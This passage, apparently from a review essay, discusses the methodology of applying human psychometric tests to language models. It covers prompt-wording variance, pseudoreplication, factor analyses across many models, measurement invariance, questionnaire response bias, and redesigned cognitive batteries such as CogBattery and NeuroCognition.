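| Primes, told to work step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Happy numbers, answer only | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Happy numbers, told to work step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |

The March and June versions of GPT-4 were about equally good at counting happy numbers when the prompt did not ask them to write out their steps. When it did, their results differed greatly, because the March version wrote out its steps and the June version mostly ignored the instruction. GPT-4's average response fell from over 2,000 characters in March to 10 in June. The update seems to have changed whether GPT-4 wrote out its working, not its ability to do the sums. That supports the reply's distinction between capability, which a model acquires mainly in pre-training, and behaviour, which later training can alter with little compute. Finding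 another prompt that made the June version write out its steps would test this directly.

Users can find it hard to tell the two apart, since in either case a prompt that worked in March stopped working in June. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) thought that OpenAI's lack of release notes might matter more than the claimed decline. Because of this drift, "GPT-4" results from different months may not be comparable. For example, Strachan and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the ChatGPT website in April 2023, while Kosinski used the June version.

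### Why 15 runs are not 15 people

Strachan and colleagues compared 15 chats with GPT-4 to about 50 people on each test. The people's scores give some idea of how people in general would do, because each person has a different education, memory and way of reading the story. The chats are more like one person taking the test 15 times and forgetting it after each attempt, so they show how one model's answers vary under one prompt.

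More chats therefore give a more precise average for that model and prompt, but no information about other models or wordings. Lin uses the term "pseudoreplication" for analysing such responses as though they came from independent participants.

The mistake can make a trivial difference look solid. Suppose two models average 80 and 81 points over 15 runs each, and each model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point between runs. The standard error of the difference is

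√(1²/15 + 1²/15) ≈ 0.37

so the one-point gap is about 2.7 standard errors, and an ordinary test would call it significant. A new wording could still easily reverse it.

One remedy Lin suggests is to average the runs into a single score for each model. A researcher can then report where that score falls among the human scores and which prompt produced it. Drawing conclusions about language models in general requires testing many of them. If a study tests fewer than about five, Lin recommends treating the results as a description of only those models.

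### How many prompts a test needs

Repeating a prompt reduces the error from random variation between runs, but it leaves the error from the choice of wording untouched. Suppose reasonable wordings of a test shift a model's score with a standard deviation of 6 points, and repeated runs of one wording vary with a standard deviation of 5. If a researcher uses *k* wordings and runs each one *r* times, the standard error of the average is

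standard error = √(6²/k + 5²/(k × r))

| Wordings | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7.8 points |
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 15 | 135 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 1 | 15 | 2.0 |

With one wording, the error never falls below 6 points, however many runs the researcher pays for. Nine wordings cut that part of the error to 6 / √9 = 2 points. For the price of 15 runs, 15 different wordings give about a third of the error that one wording does. (The error from having only a limited number of test items comes on top of this.)

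The figures in this example are invented, but *From Canonical to Complex* (2025) found similar ones with questions on thermodynamics. It used 17 prompts and ran each three times. Scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, while the averages for the prompts ranged from 36% to 54%. If those averages follow a bell curve, that range implies a standard deviation of about 4 points from the prompts themselves. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), which asked models to rank genes, some models gave nearly the same list every time they received the same prompt, but a very different list after a small rewording. A researcher who only repeated the original prompt would have thought the result was reliable.

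Martínez's 50 repeats of the bar exam's multiple-choice section covered ten combinations of prompt and temperature, so they are better evidence of a stable score than 50 repeats of one prompt would have been.

The calculation assumes that the wordings are a fair sample of those a sensible tester might use. Nine near-copies of one prompt would give little more information than one, and if all nine require a single-letter answer, averaging the results won't remove the effect of that format.

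Whether to report the average score across prompts depends on the purpose of the test. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the average for developers who want to describe how well a model performs with varied instructions. A company that will build one fixed prompt into a product cares more about the best prompt it can find, but it should test that prompt on fresh questions, because part of the prompt's lead over the others is usually luck.

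## Statistical studies of many models: do the tests measure the same abilities?

Even when a tester has dealt with contamination and prompt wording, a trustworthy vocabulary score for GPT-4 supports a guess about its reasoning only if the two abilities correlate across models as they do across people. Testing GPT-4 alone can't establish this, so some researchers have treated each model in a large group like a person in a sample and applied the statistics that psychologists use on people.

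### How factor analysis works

The main tool is factor analysis. A researcher starts with the correlations between all the tests, assumes that a few unobserved dimensions (factors) produce them, and estimates how strongly each test depends on each factor. With a single factor, the model is

test score = loading × factor + remainder

A test's loading is how strongly its score depends on the factor. The rest of the score reflects skills that only that test requires, plus measurement error. If the scores and the factor all have a standard deviation of 1 and these remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 therefore have a correlation of 0.56. The squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for, so a loading of 0.8 means the factor accounts for 64%.

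The human general factor comes from this kind of analysis. It summarises the positive correlations between people's test scores without explaining them, and psychologists have argued for a century about what causes it.

### A general factor across 591 models

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in models. They took 3,862 models with published results on Hugging Face and removed near-copies until 591 remained. They then sorted benchmark questions into 12 tests of mathematics, reading, knowledge and common sense. All 12 correlated positively, and more strongly than tests do in people:

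| | People | 591 models |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between tests | 0.45 to 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Variance accounted for by the general factor | 40% to 50% | 66% |
| Typical reliability of one test | 0.88 (Wechsler manual) | 0.97 |

Some of the difference comes from the tests. Measurement error weakens correlations, and model tests have less of it because they can include thousands of items. Dividing an average correlation by the typical reliability roughly estimates what it would be without error. The 12 tests were also all verbal or mathematical, so it is fairer to compare them with the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, which correlate at 0.55 to 0.60 in people. After correcting for error, the figures are about 0.63 to 0.68 for people and 0.75 for models, a gap less than half the size of the original.

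Nine of the 12 tests also came from one multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU. A model that handles that format badly would lose points on all nine, which would make them correlate even if they required different knowledge. The three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they gave almost the same information about how models differed.

The narrower factors are less certain than the general factor. Ilić and Gignac predicted four of them below the general one, matching a standard theory of human abilities, but that model gave impossible estimates (negative variances). They then adjusted the model to fit the same data and settled on a general factor and one narrower factor for reading and knowledge. Data from a new set of AI models would test that version better.

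They also ask whether the general factor reflects intelligence (the ability to solve new problems) or achievement (skill acquired through training on similar ones). They leave the question open, and correlations probably can't answer it. Training a model on more textbooks and exam questions would raise its scores on most of the 12 tests at once, and that alone could produce a strong general factor.

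### Three factors across 29 models

An earlier study found several abilities. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. GPT-4 was not among them. The tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, and three factors accounted for 82% of the variance. The researchers called them comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. The factors had different relationships with how the models were built:

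| Factor | Correlation with model size | Correlation with instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Language modelling | 0.49 | −0.50 |
| Reasoning | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training in following requests, tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting ordinary text. If the tuning caused both differences, developers can raise one ability and lower another in a single step, so the correlations between abilities depend partly on how developers choose to train their models.

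The analysis estimated 81 loadings from 29 models, a very small sample for this method. OpenAI and Cohere made 17 of those models. The fit was poor by the usual standards, although a second method better suited to small samples also gave three factors.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues' factors correlate with each other at 0.22 to 0.51, which is compatible with a higher-level general factor. Ilić and Gignac included no tests of next-word prediction, so they couldn't have found a separate factor for it.

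### Model size as a common cause

A general factor across models could also come from differences in scale, which have no close equivalent among human adults. Scale means the number of adjustable values (parameters) in a model and the amount of text and computing power used to train it. The largest models in Ilić and Gignac's sample had over 1,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and larger models tend to do better at almost everything.

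Suppose two tests have nothing in common except that scale helps with both:

test A = scale + noise A

test B = scale + noise B

Let scale have a variance of 4 across models, and let each noise term have a variance of 1 and be independent of everything else. Each test then has a variance of 5, and the two share a variance of 4, so

correlation = 4 / √(5 × 5) = 0.8

A general factor would account for 80% of the variance in twelve tests like these. Among models of the same size, however, only the independent noise varies, so the correlation between tests is 0. A buyer choosing between two equally large models could not use their scores on test A to predict which would do better on test B.

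Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading skill across a primary school because both increase with age. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing each child with others of the same age.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) checked how much of this happens across 4,395 open models and 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that parameter count could predict. Real models therefore fall between the two extremes of the example, because size explains some of the overlap but leaves much of it unexplained.

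The remaining correlation between tests doesn't necessarily reflect a shared ability. Parameter count is only one part of scale, and a model trained on more text can outperform a larger one trained on less. Many of the models were also adapted from the same few originals, so they share inherited strengths and weaknesses.

Kearns also argues that the general factors found in earlier studies mostly reflected model size. In the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes model size, no single factor dominates, and the largest two account for 41% and 36%. But that analysis also rescales the scores to allow for guessing and for the way scores level off near the top. Rescaling without including model size gave almost the same result (41% and 37%). The share of variance a general factor accounts for can therefore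 depend heavily on how the researcher scales the scores, and this part of the evidence doesn't show that model size produced the dominant factor.

Another of Kearns's experiments suggests that the overlap is useful for prediction. Kearns held back one task at a time and used the other 18 to predict how the best-scoring models would do on it. For all 19 tasks, these predictions were more accurate than those based on parameter count.

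It's debatable whether scale should count as a confound. Ilić and Gignac compare parameters to the density of neurons in a brain, and having a physical cause doesn't make a person's intelligence an illusion. If scale makes models better at everything, removing its effect removes part of the ability that researchers want to measure. The answer also depends on which models are compared. Scale is a fair explanation of why a huge model beats a tiny one on every test, but it doesn't help predict how two models of similar scale will differ.

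A general factor describes differences between models and gives little information about any one model's strengths and weaknesses. GPT-4 Turbo's 86-point gap between verbal and visual scores on the Wechsler scale is compatible with a strong general factor across models, especially if that factor is based on tests without pictures.

### What must be equal for scores to be comparable

Even if models and people both had a general factor, the same score could mean different things in the two groups. The condition that rules this out is measurement invariance. Its simplest version uses one equation for each item or test:

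X = intercept + loading × ability + error

*X* is the observed score. The intercept is the score that someone with an ability of zero would get, on average, and the loading is how much the score rises with each unit of ability. In the strict definition, people and models with the same ability must have the same distribution of scores, errors included. Researchers often test weaker conditions. Equal loadings mean that a given difference in ability has the same effect on scores in both groups. To compare the average scores of people and models, Lin writes, the intercepts must be equal too. (For rating scales, the equivalent condition concerns the points at which a respondent moves from one answer to the next.)

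In an invented example, a person's score on a memory test is 2 + 0.5 × ability, and a model's score is 6 + 0.5 × ability because the list to be remembered stays in its context window. If both have an ability of 10, the person scores 7 and the model scores 11. A psychologist who applied the human equation to the model's score would calculate its ability as (11 − 2) / 0.5 = 18. If the model were simply copying the list, its loading (the multiplier on ability) would be 0, and the score would not measure its memory.

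One simple check is whether people and models find the same items hard, since an item that is unusually easy for one group has a different intercept for that group. On Schlegel and colleagues' emotional intelligence tests, human and model success rates correlated at 0.46 across items. We'd expect a much higher correlation if the tests worked the same way for both groups, although using only six models adds noise.

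Formally checking whether a test measures the same thing in models and people requires a sample of each, and researchers disagree about what counts as a sample of models. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) used repeated runs of GPT-4. They gave its June 2023 snapshot a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times. One item, about being inventive, is supposed to measure open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in GPT-4, so the trait accounted for 36% of the variation in people's answers to the item and about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's.

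This evidence is weaker than it looks, because 100 runs of one model are not like 100 people. If one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, the small differences between their answers might not match the five traits either. GPT-4 also answered 18 of the items the same way every time, so the researchers had to leave those out. They accept that treating one model as a population is disputable, and use the example mainly to show how such a check works.

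None of these studies tested invariance between people and models on an ability test. Invariance therefore remains an assumption behind every comparison of GPT-4 with human norms.

### Response bias in questionnaires

The strongest evidence that tests designed for humans can fail in models comes from questionnaires and other measures without right answers. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models 29 measures of personality and attitudes to risk. Most were self-report scales, and some were tasks such as choosing between lotteries. The study included GPT-5.4 models but not GPT-4.

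Good questionnaires mix items that point in opposite directions. For a trait like neuroticism, agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the score, and agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it. Meyer and colleagues use the two kinds of item to separate the trait from response bias, which is a tendency to favour one end of the scale whatever the item says. On a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3,

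trait = 3 + (average on "worry" items − average on "cool" items) / 2

bias = (average on "worry" items + average on "cool" items) / 2 − 3

| Respondent | "Worry" items | "Cool" items | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Calm person | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Model that always answers 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Model that always answers 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

On a questionnaire with only "worry" items, a model that always answers 5 would look as anxious as an anxious person. Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to every personality item.

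If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high averages on the "worry" items should have low averages on the "cool" items. Among 20,993 people, the correlation between the two was −0.82. Among the models it was +0.68. If that correlation is ρ, the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias is

bias share = (1 + ρ) / 2

which gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the five personality traits, the share was 9% to 16% in people and 81% to 90% in models.

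Some models leaned towards the low end of the scale, so the bias isn't simply a habit of agreeing. People have a milder version of the problem. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites one estimate that people's tendency to agree with any statement has an effect of around 10%.

Bias can also make a bad measure look reliable. Psychologists often judge a questionnaire by whether its items correlate, and a model that favours high numbers produces such correlations automatically. On measures whose items all, or nearly all, pointed the same way, the models' answers correlated at 0.61 on average. On balanced measures, that correlation fell to about zero, while people's answers still correlated clearly.

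The 81% to 90% is a share of the differences between models, so it would also be high if models had very similar personalities and only moderate bias. That may partly apply to the ten commercial models, whose bias was about half that of the open ones. The commercial models' typical bias matched the human median on two of the five traits, but they were still more biased overall than the average person.

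### Why right answers give some protection

A fixed preference for one answer does less damage on a test that has right answers. Suppose a test has four options per question and the right letter is spread evenly. A model that always picks A scores 25%, the same as guessing. If a model knows 60% of the answers and picks A for the rest, it gets

60% + 40% × 25% = 70%

which is also what random guessing on the rest would give. Bias can't produce a high score on such a test, though it can lower the score of a model that picks A even when it knows better. On a questionnaire, by contrast, every answer counts towards some profile, so a biased model still gets a result that looks meaningful.

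How well a test is protected against response bias depends on how its correct answers are spread across the options. GPT-4 scored 100% on a set of HANS items whose correct answer was always "non-entailment", which makes that result as exposed to bias as a questionnaire made up entirely of "worry" items.

Models that always pick the same letter could still affect factor analyses of ability. They would score near chance on every multiple-choice test, so including them in a sample would raise all the correlations between tests. Some of the general factor may therefore come from the weakest models' failure to take the tests properly.

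### The case for dropping human tests

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using human tests on AI and build new ones. They compare the practice to putting a heart monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero wouldn't mean it had died. Because test developers calibrate items on people, the link between score and ability may not hold for models. The ability may also be the wrong one to look for in models, since psychologists defined it by studying how people differ.

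They extend the argument to benchmarks that developers describe as measures of general intelligence. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so a model that gains 10 percentage points in law and loses 50 in chemistry gets a higher average score over all questions. It would be odd to call that a rise in intelligence.

The argument is strong against inferring a human trait from a score, but much weaker against using human tests at all. Reporting that GPT-4 correctly defined most of the words on a vocabulary test doesn't require measurement invariance, because the claim is only about those words. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing people and models on the same test can be informative, and that benchmarks can rank models reliably, at least when the models have similar training data. A comparison between a person and a model doesn't meet that condition, so the researchers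 doubt that a lead on one task will carry over to the next.

They also warn of practical harm, and mention three American lawyers whom a judge sanctioned for citing court cases invented by AI. Misplaced trust clearly played a part, but they give no evidence that the trust came from test scores.

Lin replies that when a model's answers don't show the expected factors, the ability or trait may be missing, but the test may also suit models badly. Lin would therefore redesign the test before giving up on the concept. For example, "conscientiousness" in a model could mean well-organised answers and careful attention to instructions, though it can't mean self-discipline. Researchers could measure it through the model's choices in realistic scenarios instead of its statements about itself. Lin also recommends naming a measure after the behaviour it records unless someone has shown that it works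 the same way in models as in people. By that rule, the working-memory index on which GPT-4 scored 150 would be renamed something like "accuracy at repeating and reordering short lists and solving arithmetic problems".

Lin is right that a failed questionnaire doesn't prove that the trait is absent. But researchers could blame the method for every failure and never give up the concept. They can limit that risk by stating in advance which result would count against the concept. Sühr and colleagues similarly ask for studies that could prove a claim about a model's traits wrong.

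Both sides want new tests, but calibrating them requires a representative sample of models, and researchers haven't agreed on what that would be. Sühr and colleagues note that some studies choose a handful of models, while others, such as one by Kipnis and colleagues, use thousands. New models also arrive so quickly that a sample from one year may poorly represent the next year's models.

Writing the items for models doesn't guarantee that a test will work either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a questionnaire that avoided human phrasing such as "I feel". The models' answers formed five factors, and at least one factor had extremely consistent items. But there was a gap between how the models described themselves and how they behaved.

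Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, found a similar gap with human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They gave the questionnaires to 17 models, along with related practical tasks such as writing reference letters for men and women or recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users. The questionnaires were moderately reliable and correlated with one another as theory predicted, but the scores did not match what the models did in the tasks. Models with lower sexism or racism scores sometimes showed more bias in the tasks, so a developer who relied on the questionnaires could have chosen a more biased model.

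## Cognitive batteries redesigned for language models

Between 2024 and 2026, several groups rebuilt human tests for language models instead of pasting the original script into a prompt. Some also collected or reused human data for each test condition, so they could compare models' and people's mistakes as well as their total scores. The hard part is deciding which features of the original task are part of the ability being tested and which are auxiliary demands.

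### Demands that hide an ability

A test can make demands that are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. For example, putting a sum into a story about apples adds reading without making the arithmetic harder, as larger numbers would. These extra demands can hide what a young child knows. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether such demands also hurt weaker models more than stronger ones.

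They gave 13 open models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the same problems in two forms. For digit matrices and bat-and-ball sums, the high-demand form was to write the answer. In the low-demand form, the model only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the listed alternatives. For grammar, the high-demand form was to say which of two sentences was more correct, and the low-demand form compared the probabilities the model gave to the sentences themselves. If *p* is the share of right answers in each form, then

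demand gap = ln[p_low / (1 − p_low)] − ln[p_high / (1 − p_high)]

A model that scores 80% in the low-demand form and 50% in the high-demand form has a log-odds gap of ln 4 − ln 1 = 1.39. Models generally did better with lower demands, and the gap tended to shrink as models got larger, though this trend wasn't statistically significant for the sums.

Guessing may explain part of the trend. A model that can't solve digit matrices will still get some right by ranking a list of options, but almost none by writing an answer, so weak models would show a large gap even if writing the answer were no harder. The grammar test avoids this problem because guessing gives 50% in both forms. On that test, the evidence for the trend was weak (*p* = 0.046). It was stronger for predicting the last word of a passage (*p* = 0.005). The effect looks fairly well supported for language tasks and less certain for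 reasoning.

Hu and Frank couldn't include closed models such as GPT-4, because the method needs the probabilities of individual tokens.

### What a text version leaves out

Converting a test to text also removes demands, sometimes including the one the test was built around. CogBattery, the collection of 13 tasks by Hou and colleagues, lists the changes for each task. These are four of them:

| Task | What a person does | What changes for a model |
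|---|---|---|
| Digit span | Repeats digits from memory | The digits stay in view |
| Stroop | Names the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue | A written colour label replaces the ink, with no clock |
| Go/no-go | Presses a key for one colour and holds back for others | Colour words replace colours, and the model writes PRESS or WITHHOLD with no deadline |
| Word-list learning | Recalls 16 words over five rounds, then again after a delay | The written list stays in view, and the delay is only a label |

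In the first round of the word-list task, models recalled 13.5 of the 16 words on average and people recalled 7.2. People then gained about 1.5 words per round, while models got slightly worse. The task measures learning in people, but in models it mostly measures how accurately they list words that are already in the prompt.

A text version of the go/no-go task removes the key press, which probably does little harm, but it also removes the deadline. That is more serious, since people struggle to hold back largely because they have to respond fast. The Stroop task has a similar problem. People rarely name the wrong colour, so psychologists usually measure how much the conflict between the word and its colour slows them down, but a text version can only count errors.

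### Holding information and using it

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) presents NeuroCognition, a benchmark released in March 2026 that adapts three tests: matrix puzzles, a search task for spatial working memory, and card sorting. The researchers gave the tests to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

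In the search task, one of several boxes contains a token, and the test-taker opens one box at a time until they find it. The token then moves to a box that hasn't held it yet, and the search continues until the token has been in every box. The easy version has 8 boxes and one kind of token, and the hard version has 12 boxes and two kinds. A person doing the original task has to remember which boxes are empty and which have already held the token.

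A model only has what is in its prompt, so the researchers included the full history of moves. This removes the need to hold information in mind, which psychologists call maintenance. The model still has to work out from the history which boxes remain possible and choose one of them, which the researchers call manipulation. The score is

score = (tokens found / tokens required) × (1 − errors / valid guesses)

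An error means opening a box that can no longer contain a token, reopening one just found empty, or naming a box that doesn't exist. In the hard text version, OpenAI's o4-mini found all 24 tokens and made 15 errors in about 79 valid guesses, averaged over three runs:

score = (24 / 24) × (1 − 15 / 79) = 0.81

The researchers also gave the task to 11 people, with and without the history on screen. The results with the history on screen allow a comparison between the model and people who had the same information, which was missing for GPT-4's Digit Span score.

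| Version | People, no history | People, history shown | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, easy | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Text, hard | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Image, easy | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Image, hard | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.79 | under 0.01 |
| Image and text, hard | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.27 |

On the hard text version, Claude Sonnet 4 scores slightly above people who had to remember their moves and ten points below people who could see them. Only the second group worked under conditions similar to the model's, and even they couldn't take notes, while the models could write up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning before each move.

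### Bad at updating or bad at seeing

Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember the state of the boxes, while models struggle to manipulate information they already have. The conclusion about people is well supported, because their scores rose almost to the maximum when they could see the history, and they blamed their errors on forgetting.

The half about models is weaker. In the hard image version, Claude Sonnet 4 used all 144 of its guesses, and on average 127 of them named a box that didn't exist or contained no readable answer. Those guesses are failures to read the grid or follow the answer format. GPT-5's errors look more like poor tracking, since about 25 of them named a box that had already been opened or ruled out and 13 named a box that didn't exist. But nearly all of GPT-5's errors disappeared when the researchers added written feedback to the images.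 The text contained no extra information about the boxes, so GPT-5 could evidently do the updating when it didn't have to read the positions from a picture.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results also suggest a problem reading the images. It scored 0.41 on the easy image version and 0.62 on the hard one, the opposite of what a limit on memory or updating would produce. It named about 31 non-existent boxes per run on the easy version and almost none on the hard one. However, each version was run only three times, and the easy scores varied widely.

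The clearest signs of weak updating come from the hard text version, where reading is simple. Three open-weight models scored between 0.54 and 0.76 on it, though some of their errors were unreadable answers.

### Card sorting with an invisible rule

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test is easier to convert. The test-taker matches each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, without being told which rule applies, and learns only whether each match was right. After five right answers in a row, the rule changes without warning. Seeing the history helps less in this test because the test-taker still has to infer the rule from the feedback.

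Each completed rule earns 5 divided by the number of guesses it took, so someone who needs seven guesses gets 5/7, or 0.71. The final score is the average over all the rules, counting uncompleted rules as zero. On the easy text version, GPT-5 scored 0.85, compared with 0.82 for people without the history and 0.86 for people with it. GPT-5 did nearly as well with images, scoring 0.82 on the easy version, while Grok 4.1 Fast dropped from 0.84 in text to 0.11 with images.

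### Matrix puzzles, answer formats and nine people

For the matrix puzzles, the researchers took 140 picture items from an existing dataset and generated 200 new ones in text. Each cell in a text puzzle holds a string of characters, and the rule might involve the number of vowels or the order of the letters.

With pictures, GPT-5 solved 28% of the items, Gemini 3 Pro 40% and the open-weight Qwen3-VL 49%, where guessing would give 12.5%. People in an earlier study solved 81%. With text and eight options, GPT-5 solved 54% and nine volunteers averaged 43%. Haznitrama and colleagues take the reversal as evidence that the models' low scores on pictures come from their own limitations rather than from the task. That inference holds for the search task, which is the same in both forms. But the matrix puzzles use different rules in text and in pictures, so the text items may be harder for people.

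The human average is also imprecise because it comes from only nine people. Their scores had a standard deviation of 16.7 points, so the 95% margin of error on the average is about ±13 points, and GPT-5's 54% falls within that margin. The 11 people who did the other two tasks were all aged 18 to 29.

Answer format made a large difference for some models. When models had to write the missing string instead of choosing it, GPT-5 rose from 54% to 61%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56% to 39%, and Grok 4 Fast fell from 69% to 56%. People averaged about the same in both formats. But on this test the researchers left reasoning on for GPT-5 and turned it off for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast, because both tended to run out of output space. Written steps should help a model produce a string that satisfies several rules at once, so the reasoning setting may explain some of this difference.

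### Whether the new tests measure something new

Haznitrama and colleagues also ran a factor analysis of 156 models' scores on ten standard benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance. They argue that current benchmarks largely measure the same thing and that NeuroCognition measures abilities these benchmarks miss.

The analysis supports the point about existing benchmarks, with the usual caveat that model size may be a common cause. It didn't include the three new tests, so it can't show that NeuroCognition is different. Across the ten models that took those tests, the average NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks (74% shared variance), so the combined score seems to follow general capability about as closely as an ordinary benchmark does.

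The picture puzzles are more likely to measure something separate, since they correlated at only 0.09 with the general average. But with only ten models, the 95% interval for that correlation is wide, from roughly −0.6 to 0.7.

Versions of the search and card tasks that were hard for one person tended to be hard for others, with a typical rank correlation of 0.79 between any two people. The difficulty rankings for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro correlated with those for people at 0.72 and 0.79, while the other eight models showed no agreement or the reverse order. Comparing these rankings is a modest step towards testing measurement invariance, which the researchers acknowledge they assumed.

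### CogBattery: the same effects with different errors

Hou and colleagues covered far more models and tasks. They tested 54 open-weight models, with 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters, and compared the results in each condition with published human data, most of it from records of individual participants. They didn't test GPT-4 or any other closed model.

Models often showed an effect in the same direction as people while making quite different mistakes. In the *n*-back task, a lure is a letter that matches a nearby position but not the required one. Both people and models labeled lures as matches more often than they did ordinary non-matching letters. But models labeled 32.8% of the ordinary non-matching letters as matches, against 7.1% for people, a difference that the lure effect alone does not show.

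In the Stroop task, people's accuracy fell from 97.6% without conflict to 92.5% with it, and the models' fell from 92.6% to 55.5%. The models answered with the written word on 37.6% of the conflict trials, about five-sixths of their errors, so they were mostly following the wrong source of information rather than picking colours at random.

Some of these gaps nearly close in larger models. The table gives each gap as the models' result minus people's, first for all 54 models and then for the nine with at least 27 billion parameters:

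| Measure | People | All models | Gap | Gap, nine largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit span: forward minus backward accuracy | 0.05 | 0.42 | +0.37 | +0.15 |
| 2-back: false alarms on ordinary letters | 0.07 | 0.33 | +0.26 | +0.35 |
| Stroop: extra errors with conflict | 0.05 | 0.37 | +0.32 | +0.04 |
| Go/no-go: false alarms | 0.21 | 0.25 | +0.04 | −0.21 |
| False-belief stories: accuracy | 0.98 | 0.77 | −0.21 | −0.08 |
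| Confidence: AUROC | 0.71 | 0.57 | −0.14 | −0.03 |

The nine largest models gave no false alarms on the go/no-go task, so they were less human-like on that measure because they were better at withholding responses. Their *n*-back gap didn't shrink, but its interval is wide, from 0.10 to 0.64, because it is based on nine models.

Reasoning in writing before answering may matter more than model size on the *n*-back. Three of the smaller models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, reason this way, and only they separated matches from lures better than people did. The largest models had to answer directly.

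### Confidence ratings and unused wagers

CogBattery also shows that an answer format can hide information a model has. On two-choice general-knowledge questions, models stated more confidence than people but were right less often, and their stated confidence did a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones. For 41 models, Hou and colleagues could also read the probabilities the model assigned to the two options when it answered. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.57 for the same models' stated confidence (0.5 is chance).

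In another task, each model classified strings of letters and bet one or two sweets on each answer. Thirty-seven of the 54 models always made the same bet. One version of Google's Gemma 3 classified 87% of the strings correctly but always bet one sweet. Much of the models' apparent caution was a preference for a label. When the researchers relabelled the bets A and B and swapped the labels, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever bet it stood for.

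The researchers also checked whether their psychological headings, such as "working memory" and "cognitive control", describe real groupings in models. If they do, a model's scores on the other tasks under a heading should help predict its score on a new task under that heading. Adding those scores reduced the prediction error by 3%, and about one in seven random groupings of the same sizes did at least as well. The test could have missed a weak grouping, but it gives no reason to use the human headings for models.

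CogBattery's main weakness is that nobody gave its text versions to people, so when a model's results differ from the human data, the cause may be the model or the conversion to text. Haznitrama and colleagues tested far fewer people, but those people took the same versions as the models.

### CogBench and the difference between score and strategy

An earlier battery had already separated how well a model does from how it does it. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024), in *CogBench*, ran seven experiments on learning and decisions with 35 models, including GPT-4. They rescaled each result so that random choices score 0 and the average person scores 1:

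rescaled score = (model − random) / (average person − random)

GPT-4 reached the human level on five of six performance scores. But none of the seven best-known models, including GPT-4, resembled people on more than half of the ten measures of behaviour.

One task offers two options with uncertain payouts and shows four results before the test-taker chooses. Someone with six choices left has a reason to try the less familiar option early, because what they learn can improve their later choices. Nearly all the best-known models earned more than people while exploring less. They mostly took whichever option had looked better so far, which happened to work well in this task.

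In a balloon task, each pump earns more but may burst the balloon, which forfeits everything earned. Two versions of Llama 2 got the same score, although one took far more risk than the other. A benchmark that recorded only scores would not have shown this difference.

Coda-Forno and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which removes one source of randomness from the models' choices. People explore partly by choosing somewhat at random, so the models' low exploration scores may partly reflect this setting.

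### The Stroop studies of 2026

Two studies published in 2026 concluded more broadly that models are weak at executive control, the ability to hold back an automatic response and follow an instruction instead. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports possible deficits in controlling attention and adapting to changes, which reasoning models often don't fully overcome. According to Hou and colleagues, that study gave seven tasks to ten models and compared their results with published norms. The "strong memory" in its title needs the same caution as GPT-4's working-memory index wherever the test material stayed in the prompt.

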